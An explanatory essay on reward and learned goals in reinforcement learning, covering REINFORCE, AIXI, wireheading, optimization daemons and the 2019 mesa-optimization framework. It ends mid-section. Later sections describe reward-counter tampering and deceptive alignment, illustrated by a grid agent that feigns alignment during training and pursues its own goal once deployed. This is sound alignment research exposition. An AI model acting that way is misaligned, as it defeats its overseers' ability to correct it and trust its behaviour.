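# Base objective and mesa-objective: what was said before 2022 about reward and a trained policy's goal

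## How reward trains a policy, and what was assumed about its goal before 2019

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves at a task by trial and error. The program tries an action without being shown the correct one, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and a learning rule adjusts the program so that actions followed by high rewards become more frequent. Engineers have used this method to make robots walk and to build AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go.

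A program that collects a lot of reward after enough training does not necessarily choose its actions because it expects them to bring reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" (July 2022) that by default it does not. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already distinguished the objective that a training process optimizes from the objective that the trained system pursues. Readers have since disagreed about how much Turner's essay added. Judging that requires knowing what the learning rule does with the reward and what people assumed about it before 2019.

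### Policy, reward and return

In the introduction to their standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a policy as a mapping from perceived states of the environment to the actions to take in those states. A policy can be a simple lookup table, but in larger systems it is usually a neural network, which is a long formula with many adjustable numbers (parameters). Changing the parameters changes the probabilities of the actions.

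Reward arrives one step at a time, but a policy is usually judged by the total. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same book, defines the return in the simplest case as the sum of all rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. An episode is one complete run, such as a game or a trip through a maze. A common choice for a maze is a reward of −1 for every step before escape. A robot that needs twelve more steps then has a return of −12, and one that needs thirty has a return of −30, so the quicker escape has the higher return.

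Training is the phase in which the learning rule uses these returns to change the parameters. In deployment, people put the policy to use, typically with its parameters frozen. Nobody needs to compute a reward at that point. If the reward is not among the policy's inputs, the policy will act the same whether anyone computes it or not. (Some systems go on learning while in use, and for those the line between the two phases blurs.)

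### One learning rule, worked through

The simplest rule for training a policy directly is REINFORCE, which Sutton and Barto credit to work by Ronald Williams in 1987 and 1992. After each action, the rule changes the parameters as follows:

change in parameters = learning rate × return × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

or, in symbols,

Δθ = α · G · ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α for the learning rate (how big a step to take), G for the return that followed the action, and π(a | s) for the probability the policy gave to action a in situation s. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of taking a in s. The rule therefore makes the policy more likely to repeat an action, in proportion to the return that followed it. Taking the gradient of the logarithm divides the update by the action's probability. Without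 this division, the rule would favor actions the policy already takes often, just because they are updated more often.

Take the smallest possible case: two actions, A and B, and episodes one step long, so that the return is just the reward. The policy has two parameters, a preference for A and a preference for B. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

probability of A = e^(preference for A) / (e^(preference for A) + e^(preference for B))

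Both preferences start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. Suppose the policy takes A and earns a reward of 1, with a learning rate of 1. Sutton and Barto derive the gradient in *Multi-armed Bandits*, their textbook's chapter on problems with a single situation, like this one. The gradient is one minus the action's probability for the action taken, here 0.5, and minus the action's probability for the other action, here −0.5. Since the reward and learning rate are both 1, the preferences change by exactly these amounts, to 0.5 and −0.5. The probability of A is now 1.649 / (1.649 + 0.607), or about 0.73.

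If the reward had been 0, both products would have been 0 and the probability of A would have stayed at 0.50. A reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.27. A second success with A raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.82, a smaller step than the first because the policy was already fairly likely to choose A.

The reward is used only as the multiplier in the update, while the choice of action depends entirely on the two preferences. Sutton and Barto note that a preference "has no interpretation in terms of reward", and that adding 1,000 to every preference leaves the probabilities unchanged. Nobody can recover the reward from the parameters, because the pair 0.5 and −0.5 would also have come from taking B and receiving −1, or from taking A with a reward of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1. A reward the policy never receives has no effect. Even if B would have given a reward of 100, the update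 toward A is the same, and B's reward starts to matter only once the policy tries B.

In one sense, the training process still maximizes reward. Sutton and Barto prove that the average update under this rule points in the direction that increases expected reward. In the example, suppose A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0, so that expected reward equals the probability of A. At the starting point, the policy takes A half the time, which raises A's preference by 0.5, and B half the time, which changes nothing. The average change is 0.25, which is also the rate at which the probability of A grows with A's preference. Training therefore moves the policy toward higher expected reward, and with suitably shrinking steps the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change increases expected reward.

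Practical versions subtract a baseline, such as the average reward so far. With a baseline of 0.5, a reward of 1 raises A's probability only to 0.62, and a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.38. An action then becomes more likely when its result is better than usual.

Not all reinforcement learning works this way. Action-value methods learn to estimate the reward that each action will bring, and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. These estimates are fitted to past rewards, so if someone changes the payoffs, the program's choices stay the same until the learning rule has revised the estimates. A third family, the actor–critic methods, uses such estimates to compute the updates but leaves the choice of action to a separate policy.

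### The agent in the textbook

Sutton and Barto describe the agent's aim in much stronger terms than the update rule seems to require. In their *Introduction*, they say the agent's "sole objective" is to collect as much reward as it can in the long run, though a few lines later they call reward the "primary basis for altering the policy", which plainly describes what it does in REINFORCE. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they write, "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." They also propose the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal.

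The two descriptions are compatible when read carefully. Sutton and Barto insist on separating the reinforcement learning problem from the methods that solve it, and warn that conflating them causes many confusions. As part of the problem, "maximize reward" is the standard for grading a solution. They also use "agent" for the learner and decision maker together, so the agent includes the learning rule, which does adjust the policy toward higher reward. Neither reading settles what a policy pursues once someone deploys it without the learning rule. But readers can easily apply the phrase "sole objective" to the trained policy as well, and Turner later criticized textbooks for inviting that.

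Sutton and Barto worry about badly chosen rewards, such as rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, which it may learn to do even when that loses the game. In the final chapter they warn that learning agents can find "unexpected ways to make their environments deliver reward", some of them dangerous. They also argue that the best reward to give an agent may differ from the designer's own objective, since an agent with little time or computing power can sometimes get closer to that objective by learning from an easier signal. In their example from evolution, animals can't observe their own reproductive fitness, so evolution gave them a liking for certain tastes. All of this concerns the gap between what the designer wants and what the reward measures. Sutton and Barto leave no gap between the reward and the agent's own goal, because they define the goal by the reward.

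### AIXI and the worry about wireheading

The strong description is correct for one class of agents. AIXI is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2007) builds it from sequential decision theory, which prescribes how to act when the probabilities are known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which supplies them when they are not. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives simpler programs more weight. It updates those weights as observations come in, calculates the total reward to expect from each possible course of action, and takes the first step of the best one. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. Hutter also constructed a reduced version for agents with limited time t and program length l, but its computation time still grows in proportion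 to t·2^l.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, write down the general form of such an agent. At each step the agent receives a percept, which contains an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. The agent holds beliefs about its environment, and its policy is the one that maximizes, according to those beliefs, the expected value of

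γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. AIXI is an agent of this type whose beliefs range over all computable environments. Compare this with the two-action example. There the reward occurred only in the update; here the choice of action consists of a calculation about future reward. Nobody has to train such an agent to care about reward, because the definition already has it maximizing reward.

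An agent of this kind can take an obvious shortcut by taking over the reward signal and leaving the task undone. This is usually called wireheading, a word from science fiction about people who run a current into the pleasure centres of their brains. Suppose a planning robot earns 1 for each empty can it collects and expects to find a can on 80% of its steps. It also believes that it could use one step to get at its own reward counter and then set the reward to 1 on every later step. If we ignore the discount γ, collecting cans for the n remaining steps gives an expected reward of 0.8n, while the shortcut gives n − 1, which is higher when n is more than 5. The robot need not have touched the counter before, as long as it believes the counter is there.

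Sutton and Barto's textbook framework rules out reward tampering by stipulation. It always places the computation of reward outside the agent, because that computation defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a reasonable way to set up a learning problem, but a real robot's reward counter is a physical object within reach of its arm. Everitt and Hutter, who cite a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau for the point, treat a short-circuited reward signal as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

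### Dewey's reward maximizer and utility maximizer

In *Learning what to value*, Dewey (2011) took this problem as a reason to abandon reward altogether. He argued that reinforcement learning, used in the real world, can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. Since people don't have that goal, he argued, very capable agents of this sort would often act in conflict with human goals.

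Dewey's alternative changes one term in the formula. Write h for a possible complete history of the agent's actions and observations. Both agents weigh each history by how probable it is, given the action under consideration, and differ in what they add up:

reward maximizer: sum over h of P(h | action) × (total reward in h)

utility maximizer: sum over h of P(h | action) × U(h)

U is a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each history, and the designers build it into the agent. For the can-collecting robot, let U be the number of cans collected. Searching for n steps is still worth 0.8n, but seizing the reward counter is now worth nothing, since it brings in no cans. Rewriting U to return an enormous number is also worth nothing to the robot. Dewey argued that an agent evaluates such a plan with the U it has now, and rewriting U brings in no cans.

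The argument is sound but leaves a loophole. U takes the agent's observations as its input, so a robot that can tamper with its own camera might still produce a history that looks full of cans. Nobody knew how to write down a U that captures what people want, either. Dewey therefore proposed another design, the value learner. It starts out uncertain about which utility function is right, treats some of its observations as evidence, and maximizes the average over the candidates, weighted by how likely each is given that evidence.

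In all of these designs the goal is a term in a formula that the designer wrote. Dewey's reward maximizer pursues reward because its rule for choosing actions is to maximize reward. Dewey's equations don't address whether a policy produced by a process like REINFORCE would also pursue reward.

### From agents designed for reward to agents trained by it

Other writers crossed from the one question to the other without remarking on it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, has a footnote on the reinforcement learning agents of the day, in which the two authors call maximizing expected reward the "only goal" these agents have. They added that an agent like that might wirehead, and cited Dewey along with Ring and Orseau. But those papers analyse idealized agents that plan for reward by definition, while the reinforcement learning systems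 of 2012 were products of training. (Muehlhauser and Helm did doubt that such a system could become superintelligent, on the grounds that it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.)

A more careful version appears in a passage of *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. The passage describes a future system that learns well and is no longer confined to a video game. Such a system could modify its reward "sensor" to always report the maximum, then resist anyone who tried to change it back. The passage correctly calls this a "formally correct solution to the reinforcement learning problem", since no other behaviour earns more total reward. But it gives no reason to think that training would find this solution. The planning robot needed only a belief about the counter to tamper with it, whereas a policy trained with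 REINFORCE moves toward tampering only after it has tampered and collected the reward. If that happens during training, the update strengthens tampering exactly as it strengthened action A. If it never happens, no update directly favours tampering, however large the reward would have been.

Training might still produce a network that does its own planning with reward as the aim, and such a network could wirehead at its first opportunity. The main disagreement came to be over how likely this is.

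Everitt and Hutter come closest to connecting the two kinds of agent. They concede that practical agents are rarely perfect Bayesian reasoners, but argue that any intelligent agent has an incentive to approximate that ideal, so agents may converge on it as they grow more intelligent. I accept this as a claim about how such agents would reason, but it gives little indication of what they would aim at, because an agent that values cans has the same incentive to reason well as one that values reward. Everitt and Hutter also caution against reading too much into Bayesian results when dealing with neural networks.

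### Optimization daemons

A separate line of thought started from what a search process produces and reached nearly the opposite worry. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces the idea to a thread by Wei Dai on the SL4 mailing list, and dates the article that made it more widely known to about 2016. That article, also titled *Optimization daemons*, appeared on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of AI alignment. Its central claim is that strong optimization pressure on a system can turn the system into an optimizer with its own aims, which the article calls a daemon of the original process.

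Humans are the standard example. Natural selection favoured DNA that made copies of itself, and in one lineage it produced brains that could plan. At first, what those brains pursued went with reproduction, which is why selection kept those goals. Then people began to share ideas, their abilities grew quickly, and their circumstances changed. Pursuing their goals no longer reliably went with copying their DNA. The article applies this pattern to an artificial general intelligence that heavily optimizes one of its own internal parts. A daemon might emerge in that part whose goal is to maximize something that used to correlate with available memory.

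Arbital lists four safeguards and recommends that at least one hold wherever anything is under optimization pressure. The pressure could be too weak to create a daemon, which seemed true of every system at the time. The space of possible solutions could be too restricted to contain one, as with a three-layer network of fewer than a trillion neurons. The AI could understand the danger well enough to avoid it, or it could create only subordinate systems that share all its goals and safety properties.

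A wireheading agent's goal is the training signal itself. A daemon's goal is something other than the outer process's target that happened to correlate with that target while the process was running. The daemon fits the two-action example better, because that policy's preferences also contain no information about the reward that produced them. The evidence for daemons was thin, however. It consisted of one historical case, natural selection, which keeps or discards whole organisms, whereas REINFORCE makes many small changes to a single policy.

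Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the term "daemon" because they considered the daemon framework potentially misleading and thought the word carried "anthropomorphic connotations" from its origin in discussions about humans and evolution. They kept the evolutionary story as an analogy, but replaced natural selection with ordinary machine learning.

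## 2019: "Risks from Learned Optimization" separates two objectives

Engineers who train a network choose an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm finds the parameters. Hubinger and colleagues asked whether the resulting network pursues an objective of its own and, if so, whether that is the objective the engineers trained it on. Their paper consists of definitions, a couple of formulas and a long series of arguments about what training is likely to produce. It contains no experiments, and they called the work speculative.

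### Optimized for something, optimizing for nothing

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer compared possible tools for the job and picked a good one. In the vocabulary of Hubinger and colleagues, holding water is the cap's purpose, but the cap has no goal, because it doesn't compare options or optimize for anything itself. The same is usually true of an image classifier. A learning algorithm reduced its error rate, but the finished network only turns pictures into labels.

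"Risks from Learned Optimization" reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective function represented inside the system. Learning algorithms meet this definition because they search through possible parameter settings. A chess program that looks ahead also meets it. A lookup table listing that program's move for every position would play identically but would not be an optimizer, because the definition concerns what happens inside a system.

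The two-action policy trained earlier isn't an optimizer either. REINFORCE did the optimizing during training, and the policy draws an action from the probabilities determined by its two preferences.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why "Risks from Learned Optimization" defines optimizers by their internals. He and his coauthors wanted to estimate how likely training is to produce one. When several networks would behave equally well in training, which one it produces depends on the internal structures the learning algorithm favors, such as simple ones. It is much easier to ask how simple a search procedure is than to ask the same about "anything whose behavior looks goal-directed", because that category includes mechanisms of every kind. Hubinger acknowledged that the narrow definition doesn't cover every trained system that people might worry about.

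### Three kinds of objective

The base optimizer is the process that searches over possible trained systems, usually some form of gradient descent. Its criterion is the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. If the trained system is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose between its own possible outputs is the mesa-objective. They use *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*, because a mesa-optimizer is one level below the base optimizer.

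Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective the base optimizer found that led to good performance in training. A trained system has a mesa-objective only if it performs search. A network that runs on learned heuristics instead has no mesa-objective to compare with the reward.

A mesa-optimizer is the whole network, and the paper warns against thinking of it as a small agent inside the network. TreeQN, an existing system, comes close to being a mesa-optimizer because it searches a tree of predicted future states when estimating how good each action is. Its designers built in that search, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar procedure without anyone intending it.

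The third term, behavioral objective, means the objective a system appears to pursue, judged from its behavior. "Risks from Learned Optimization" proposes to define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed actions, would recover. This definition is inexact because many reward functions fit the same actions, as the paper later notes. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense, which is to behave exactly like a bottle cap.

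On AXRP, Hubinger's example of a system with a behavioral objective but perhaps no mesa-objective was OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. The agents looked as if they were trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that inside they were mostly a "grab bag of heuristics" that training had kept because they led to wins. Observers easily infer "it is trying to win" from "we trained it to win" and "it looks as if it is trying to win", but that inference can be wrong.

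Inspecting a system's internals can also lead to mistakes about its mesa-objective. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, described a badly written maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of the path and a function called "my_maximizer" actually minimizes. The labels suggest that the program looks for long paths, but it finds short ones. Hubinger replied that the real objective is the negative of the one labelled "utility", and that anyone inspecting a network needs tools good enough to avoid this kind of mistake. The example also shows that "explicitly represented" is a looser condition than the definition suggests, since what counts as the objective depends on how the rest of the program uses it.

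### When training would favor search

Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search becomes more useful when a system must handle more varied situations, and they offer a toy model of this.

Suppose an environment comes in N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy. Measure the work of choosing a policy in bits, where one bit cuts the set of candidates in half. The base optimizer can do P bits of work in total. Building a network that can do x bits of searching by itself uses up f(x) of them. The base optimizer spends the rest on tuning the network's behavior, and has to spread that tuning over all N versions. The network, on the other hand, can devote its whole search to the version it is actually in. The total for each version is therefore

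(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest.

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 2 versions, the best x is 1 bit and the total is 500.5, only slightly more than the 500 from tuning alone. With 50 versions, the best x is 25 bits and the total is 7.5 + 25 = 32.5, compared with 20 from tuning alone, so most of the total now comes from optimization inside the trained network.

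Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications. The most important is probably the assumption that tuning for one version of the task doesn't help with any other. Networks often learn behaviors that carry over between tasks, and the more they do, the weaker the case for search.

Their other argument is about compression. A turn-by-turn description of the route through a large maze is long, while a general procedure for finding a route through any maze is short. A base optimizer that favors short descriptions might therefore find the general procedure even if it trains on only one maze. A preference for fast computation makes this less likely, because search takes time when the network runs.

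"Risks from Learned Optimization" stated in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. Two years later, Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that most systems at the time probably did not have the internal structure of a mesa-optimizer, but he was fairly confident that search would be a component of future models.

### The two-level formula

Assume that training has produced a mesa-optimizer and that it finds the best policy for its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues then sum up the relation between the two objectives in two lines:

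θ* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

where π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

θ stands for the parameters, π for a policy and E for an expected value, and "argmax" means "the choice that makes the following quantity largest". The first line describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy does best on O_base. The second line describes the trained system, whose parameters θ contain the mesa-objective and which adopts the policy π_θ that does best on O_mesa.

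O_mesa does not appear in the first line of the formula. The base objective scores the policy, and the mesa-objective affects the score only through the policy it leads to. If two settings of the parameters contain different mesa-objectives but lead to the same actions on the training data, they get the same score.

The formula describes an ideal selection among finished systems, but actual training differs in two ways. Engineers often add a penalty on large parameters, which acts directly but crudely on the network's internals. Gradient steps also depend on how the parameters produce the output, so two networks that behave identically can change differently after the same reward. The formula leaves out this dependence, though one of the paper's later arguments relies on it.

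Hubinger and colleagues write that once training is over, the system's output "no longer depends on the base objective". They conclude that a mesa-optimizer's behavior in new situations will follow its mesa-objective more reliably than the base objective, because it computes its actions from the mesa-objective.

However, a system that searches with a faulty model of a new environment may serve neither objective. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

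### The maze with red doors

The paper's toy example of a mismatch is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The base objective, O_base, is 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training happen to be red, so another objective, O_alt, which is 1 if the agent reaches something red, always gives the same score as O_base. After training, the agent is placed in mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

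| What the agent reaches | O_base | O_alt |
|---|---|---|
| Training: a red door | 1 | 1 |
| Later: a blue door | 1 | 0 |
| Later: a red object that isn't a door | 0 | 1 |

The agent might go to the blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues call this robust alignment: the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across different situations. Or it might make its way skilfully through each maze to the red objects. They call this pseudo-alignment, agreement on the training data that doesn't hold everywhere else. The agent might also get lost, which is an ordinary failure to generalize. Pseudo-alignment worries them more because the agent's abilities carry over to the new mazes while its objective doesn't, leaving a competent system that does the wrong thing. (Researchers later ran experiments much like this one.)

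The reward does not determine which of the two goals an agent learns. An agent that heads for doors earns the same return in every training maze as one that heads for red things, so a rule like REINFORCE multiplies its updates by the same numbers in both cases.

O_base in this example is a function of what happens in the maze. An agent with O_base as its mesa-objective would pursue doors and would gain nothing by tampering with its reward counter, for the same reason as Dewey's utility maximizer. A wireheading agent would have a different mesa-objective, such as "1 if the counter shows 1", which agrees with O_base as long as nobody touches the counter. Hubinger and colleagues do not discuss wireheading, but by their definitions this agent would be pseudo-aligned, like the one that pursues red things.

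### The evolution analogy

Hubinger and colleagues also restate the evolutionary story behind optimization daemons in their own terms. Evolution is the base optimizer, passing on genes is roughly its base objective, and human brains are mesa-optimizers with objectives of their own. Plants only follow built-in responses, so they have no mesa-objective. Humans plan, so they can do things that are entirely new from the standpoint of evolution, such as building computers. Some of their choices, such as not having children, score badly on the base objective.

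"Risks from Learned Optimization" says in a footnote that its analogy with evolution is not expected to "live up to intense scrutiny". It offers the analogy as an evocative comparison and, to some extent, a proof that mesa-optimizers can exist. It also notes that evolution selects DNA, which determines the structure of a brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets each parameter of a network directly. On AXRP, Hubinger warned that it is easy to go astray by thinking too much about humans, and called them a "relatively non-central" case of mesa-optimization. Still, evolution was the only known process that had trained a highly intelligent system.

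### Inner and outer alignment

With two objectives, a system can depart from its designers' intentions in two ways. Hubinger and colleagues define the outer alignment problem as making the base objective match what the programmers want, and the inner alignment problem as making the mesa-objective match the base objective. The outer problem is the traditional worry about badly chosen rewards. In the maze, rewarding the agent for reaching doors when the designers wanted it to leave the building would be an outer failure, and getting an agent that pursues red things would be an inner failure.

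The inner problem arises only if there is a mesa-optimizer. If engineers could reliably prevent mesa-optimizers from forming, they would not have to solve it.

Dividing the problem this way suggests writing down the right objective and then getting the system to adopt it. Turner later rejected that plan. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarizes his criticism. He argued that capturing what people want in a loss function, training on it and getting the AI to care only about that function each involve an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. The 2019 paper does treat a mesa-objective equal to the base objective as the successful outcome.

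### How the wrong objective can score well

Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective can still do well in training, and illustrate most of them with cleaning robots.

In proxy alignment, the system pursues something that correlates with the base objective in training. For example, a robot whose objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor cleans well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust back and sweep it again. Another robot's objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, but the robot later finds that vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant works better.

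The first robot's objective is to sweep, and sweeping makes the floor clean. The second robot's objective is to fill the bag, and it cleans the floor in order to do that. In the general case, increasing some third quantity raises both the base objective and the mesa-objective during training, so a system that increases this quantity to pursue its mesa-objective also raises the base objective.

In approximate alignment, the network can't represent the base objective exactly and ends up with something close to it. The paper's last kind, suboptimality alignment, depends on a mistake. For example, a robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence might clean a room because it falsely believes that cleaning destroys the dirt, and it would stop being useful once it learned otherwise.

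Hubinger and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete. When asked on AXRP how much it covers, Hubinger said proxy alignment alone probably accounts for half of the possible cases.

### Why training might favor another objective

The simplest reason is that the training data may not determine which objective is the right one. Hubinger and colleagues call this unidentifiability. If many objectives agree with the base objective throughout training, most of the mesa-objectives that do well will differ from it. This is a counting argument, so it is weak if the learning algorithm strongly favors the right objective for other reasons, even when many wrong ones fit the data.

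The problem can remain even when the data show which event the reward depends on. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the reward depends only on the lamp. A careful observer could tell that the reward depends on the lamp, because the reward arrives when the lamp lights, ten seconds after the press. But an agent whose objective is to press the button and an agent whose objective is to light the lamp will both press as often as they can, at the same times, so the base objective gives them the same score.

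Another reason is that proxies save computation. Hubinger and colleagues describe a proxy as a form of pre-computation, in which training determines in advance which things are useful for the base objective and the trained system then pursues them. In their example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing its toe without that reasoning. The system can use the saved computation to make better plans. For this to work, the proxy needs a fairly stable link to the base objective, but not a perfect one.

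Training may select a proxy even when the data distinguish it from the base objective. Hubinger made this point on AXRP when Filan asked whether richer training data would solve the problem. Engineers often stop training before the network fits all the data, and training can then favor a simple proxy that gets a few cases wrong over the exact objective.

Penalizing slow computation is an obvious precaution because it makes search less likely, but by the same reasoning it also makes any search that does develop more likely to use a proxy that is quick to compute. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah generalized this point in a comment on *The Inner Alignment Problem* (evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a forum version of this part of the paper. He said that whatever pushes training toward shortcuts makes mesa-optimizers rarer, but makes those that do appear more likely to have the wrong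 objective. Hubinger, who posts as evhub, agreed with this as a general lesson but named one exception, building the search procedure into the system by hand, which seems to help with both problems.

Proxies can also take less space to describe than the base objective. There are more wrong objectives than right ones, so some of the wrong ones are probably simpler. The difference is largest when the system's inputs contain little information about the base objective. Early humans could feel pain and taste food, but their senses gave them no information about DNA. Evolution would have had to build a complete model of DNA into the brain to make people care about it.

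### Subprocess interdependence

The reasons so far compare finished systems by their score, speed or simplicity. The last reason, which Hubinger and colleagues call subprocess interdependence, concerns the order in which training builds a system.

Gradient descent is local: it adjusts each parameter in whatever direction improves the base objective, given the current values of all the others. How much a new mechanism helps therefore depends on what the network already does. A mechanism that would be very useful in combination with several others may not help at all until those others exist, and no update favors it before then. Mechanisms that depend on little else therefore tend to develop first.

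A system that pursues a proxy needs a subprocess that predicts how its actions affect the proxy. If achieving the proxy is necessary for doing well on the base objective, a system that pursues the base objective itself needs this subprocess too. It also needs a second one, which predicts how the proxy affects the base objective and is useless without the first.

In an invented example, a cleaning robot scores 0.2 with neither subprocess and 0.9 with both. With only the one that predicts where its movements will sweep, it scores 0.7. With only the one that predicts how sweeping affects cleanliness, it still scores 0.2, because it can't control where it sweeps. At the start, adding the first subprocess raises the score by 0.5, while adding the second doesn't raise it. The updates therefore build the first, and only then does adding the second raise the score, by 0.2.

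Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a mesa-optimizer might first become competent at pursuing proxies and only afterwards, possibly, become aligned with the base objective. They call the argument informal and make it conditional on the system's computation dividing neatly into such parts. (In the first forum version by evhub and colleagues, the key sentence had it backwards, with the proxy needing more subprocesses. Shah noticed, and Hubinger corrected it.)

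This is the only one of the four arguments that relies on how each update changes the existing network. It applies only to early training, since it leaves open whether later updates replace the proxy or merely add to it.

One possible remedy for all these problems is adversarial training, in which engineers look for situations where the proxy and the base objective disagree and reward the system for following the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to become exponentially harder as the base objective gets more complex. If an objective takes k bits to write down, there are 2^k − 1 shorter bit strings that might encode a rival. That is about a million for 20 bits and about a trillion for 40. A single situation can rule out many rivals, so engineers may not need this many tests, but they still have to find the right situations.

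### Internalizing the base objective and modelling it

With enough training on sufficiently varied tasks, a mesa-optimizer would have to represent the base objective in some form, or it would keep scoring worse than it could. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two forms and credit the distinction to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

In internalization, parameter updates change the mesa-objective until it matches the base objective. In modelling, the base objective becomes part of what the system knows about the world, and the mesa-objective can stay the same. The system will often get information about the base objective through its inputs. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that forecasts the share prices of technology companies. To do this well, the agent may need to read about current AI, and it could learn from this how people train systems like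 itself.

In the maze, an agent that has internalized the base objective goes to doors because it searches for ways to reach them. An agent that has only modelled the base objective could represent the fact that training rewards reaching doors and still search for ways to reach red things. What it does then depends on whether going to doors helps it reach red things later.

### Deceptive alignment in a 3×3 grid

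Suppose training updates will change a system's objective if it scores badly on the base objective. A system that takes this into account in its plans can preserve its current objective by scoring well, so it will behave as if aligned until the threat of modification has passed. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and illustrate it with a small grid.

The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a 3×3 grid, with corner A at the top left and corner B at the top right. The base objective is to reach A in as few steps as possible. The mesa-objective is to reach B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, two for training and three for deployment. If the agent makes a wrong move in a training episode, an update replaces its mesa-objective with the base objective, and it goes to A from then on. The agent knows all of this, including that its parameters stay fixed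 after the second episode.

| Plan | Episodes 1–5 | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B, A, A, A, A | 1 |
| Wait one episode | A, B, A, A, A | 1 |
| Wait until training ends | A, A, B, B, B | 3 |

The agent does best by its own objective if it goes to A twice and then to B three times. This is also the only plan that scores perfectly on the base objective during training, even though it leads to the fewest visits to A overall.

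Under these rules, an agent that waits visits B once per deployment episode, while an agent that doesn't wait visits B only once in total. Waiting is better for the agent if there is more than one deployment episode. This result depends heavily on the assumption that one wrong move replaces the entire objective. Hubinger and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that gradient descent as practised in 2019 makes only a small change after any single mistake. The agent would then lose less by visiting B early, so waiting would have a smaller advantage.

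They also consider an agent that can't tell which episode it is in. Suppose it goes to B with probability p each time. The expected number of visits is

1 − (1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p)²

The first two terms give the chance that the agent visits B during training, which ends its visits there. The last term covers the case in which it finishes training unchanged. Hubinger and colleagues give the best value of p as about 0.61, but the grid's stated payoffs give 5/9, or about 0.56, for an average of 1.13 visits. Always going to B yields exactly 1 visit, so even this agent does slightly better by sometimes not going there.

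### The three conditions

For deceptive alignment to occur, Hubinger and colleagues argue, three things must be true of the mesa-optimizer:

1. Its objective extends across parameter updates, so that what happens in later episodes matters to it.
2. It can model the fact that training selects it for a base objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, because training ends or because of something it does.

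An agent whose objective covers only the current episode has no reason to sacrifice anything now, and will go to B. An agent that doesn't connect its present behavior with later changes to itself will do the same. An agent that expects the threat to last forever gains nothing by waiting.

The paper gives the least support for the first condition. It mentions training setups in which actions have lasting effects from one episode to the next, and says it is unclear when else an objective that concerns later episodes would form. On AXRP, Filan pressed Hubinger on how training could favor such an objective, since nothing that happens after an update can have affected the score that update is based on.

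Hubinger answered that a system could come to care about other episodes even if training did not favor it. A system that learned to collect red things within an episode might discover that other episodes contain red things too. It would ignore those only if its objective had an extra restriction, which training gave it no reason to develop. Hubinger called this argument "very hand-wavy" and the question a big open one. Asked which of the paper's arguments were most secure, Hubinger was fairly confident about simple, fast proxies and less confident about deception, of which nobody had an example in 2021. Hubinger still guessed that deceptive alignment accounted for most of the existential risk from AI, because people wouldn't notice it until they could no longer correct it.

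### Ways to end up with the base objective after all

Hubinger and colleagues see three ways that continued training could lead a system to behave perfectly by the standard of the base objective. In two of them, the system actually ends up aimed at that objective.

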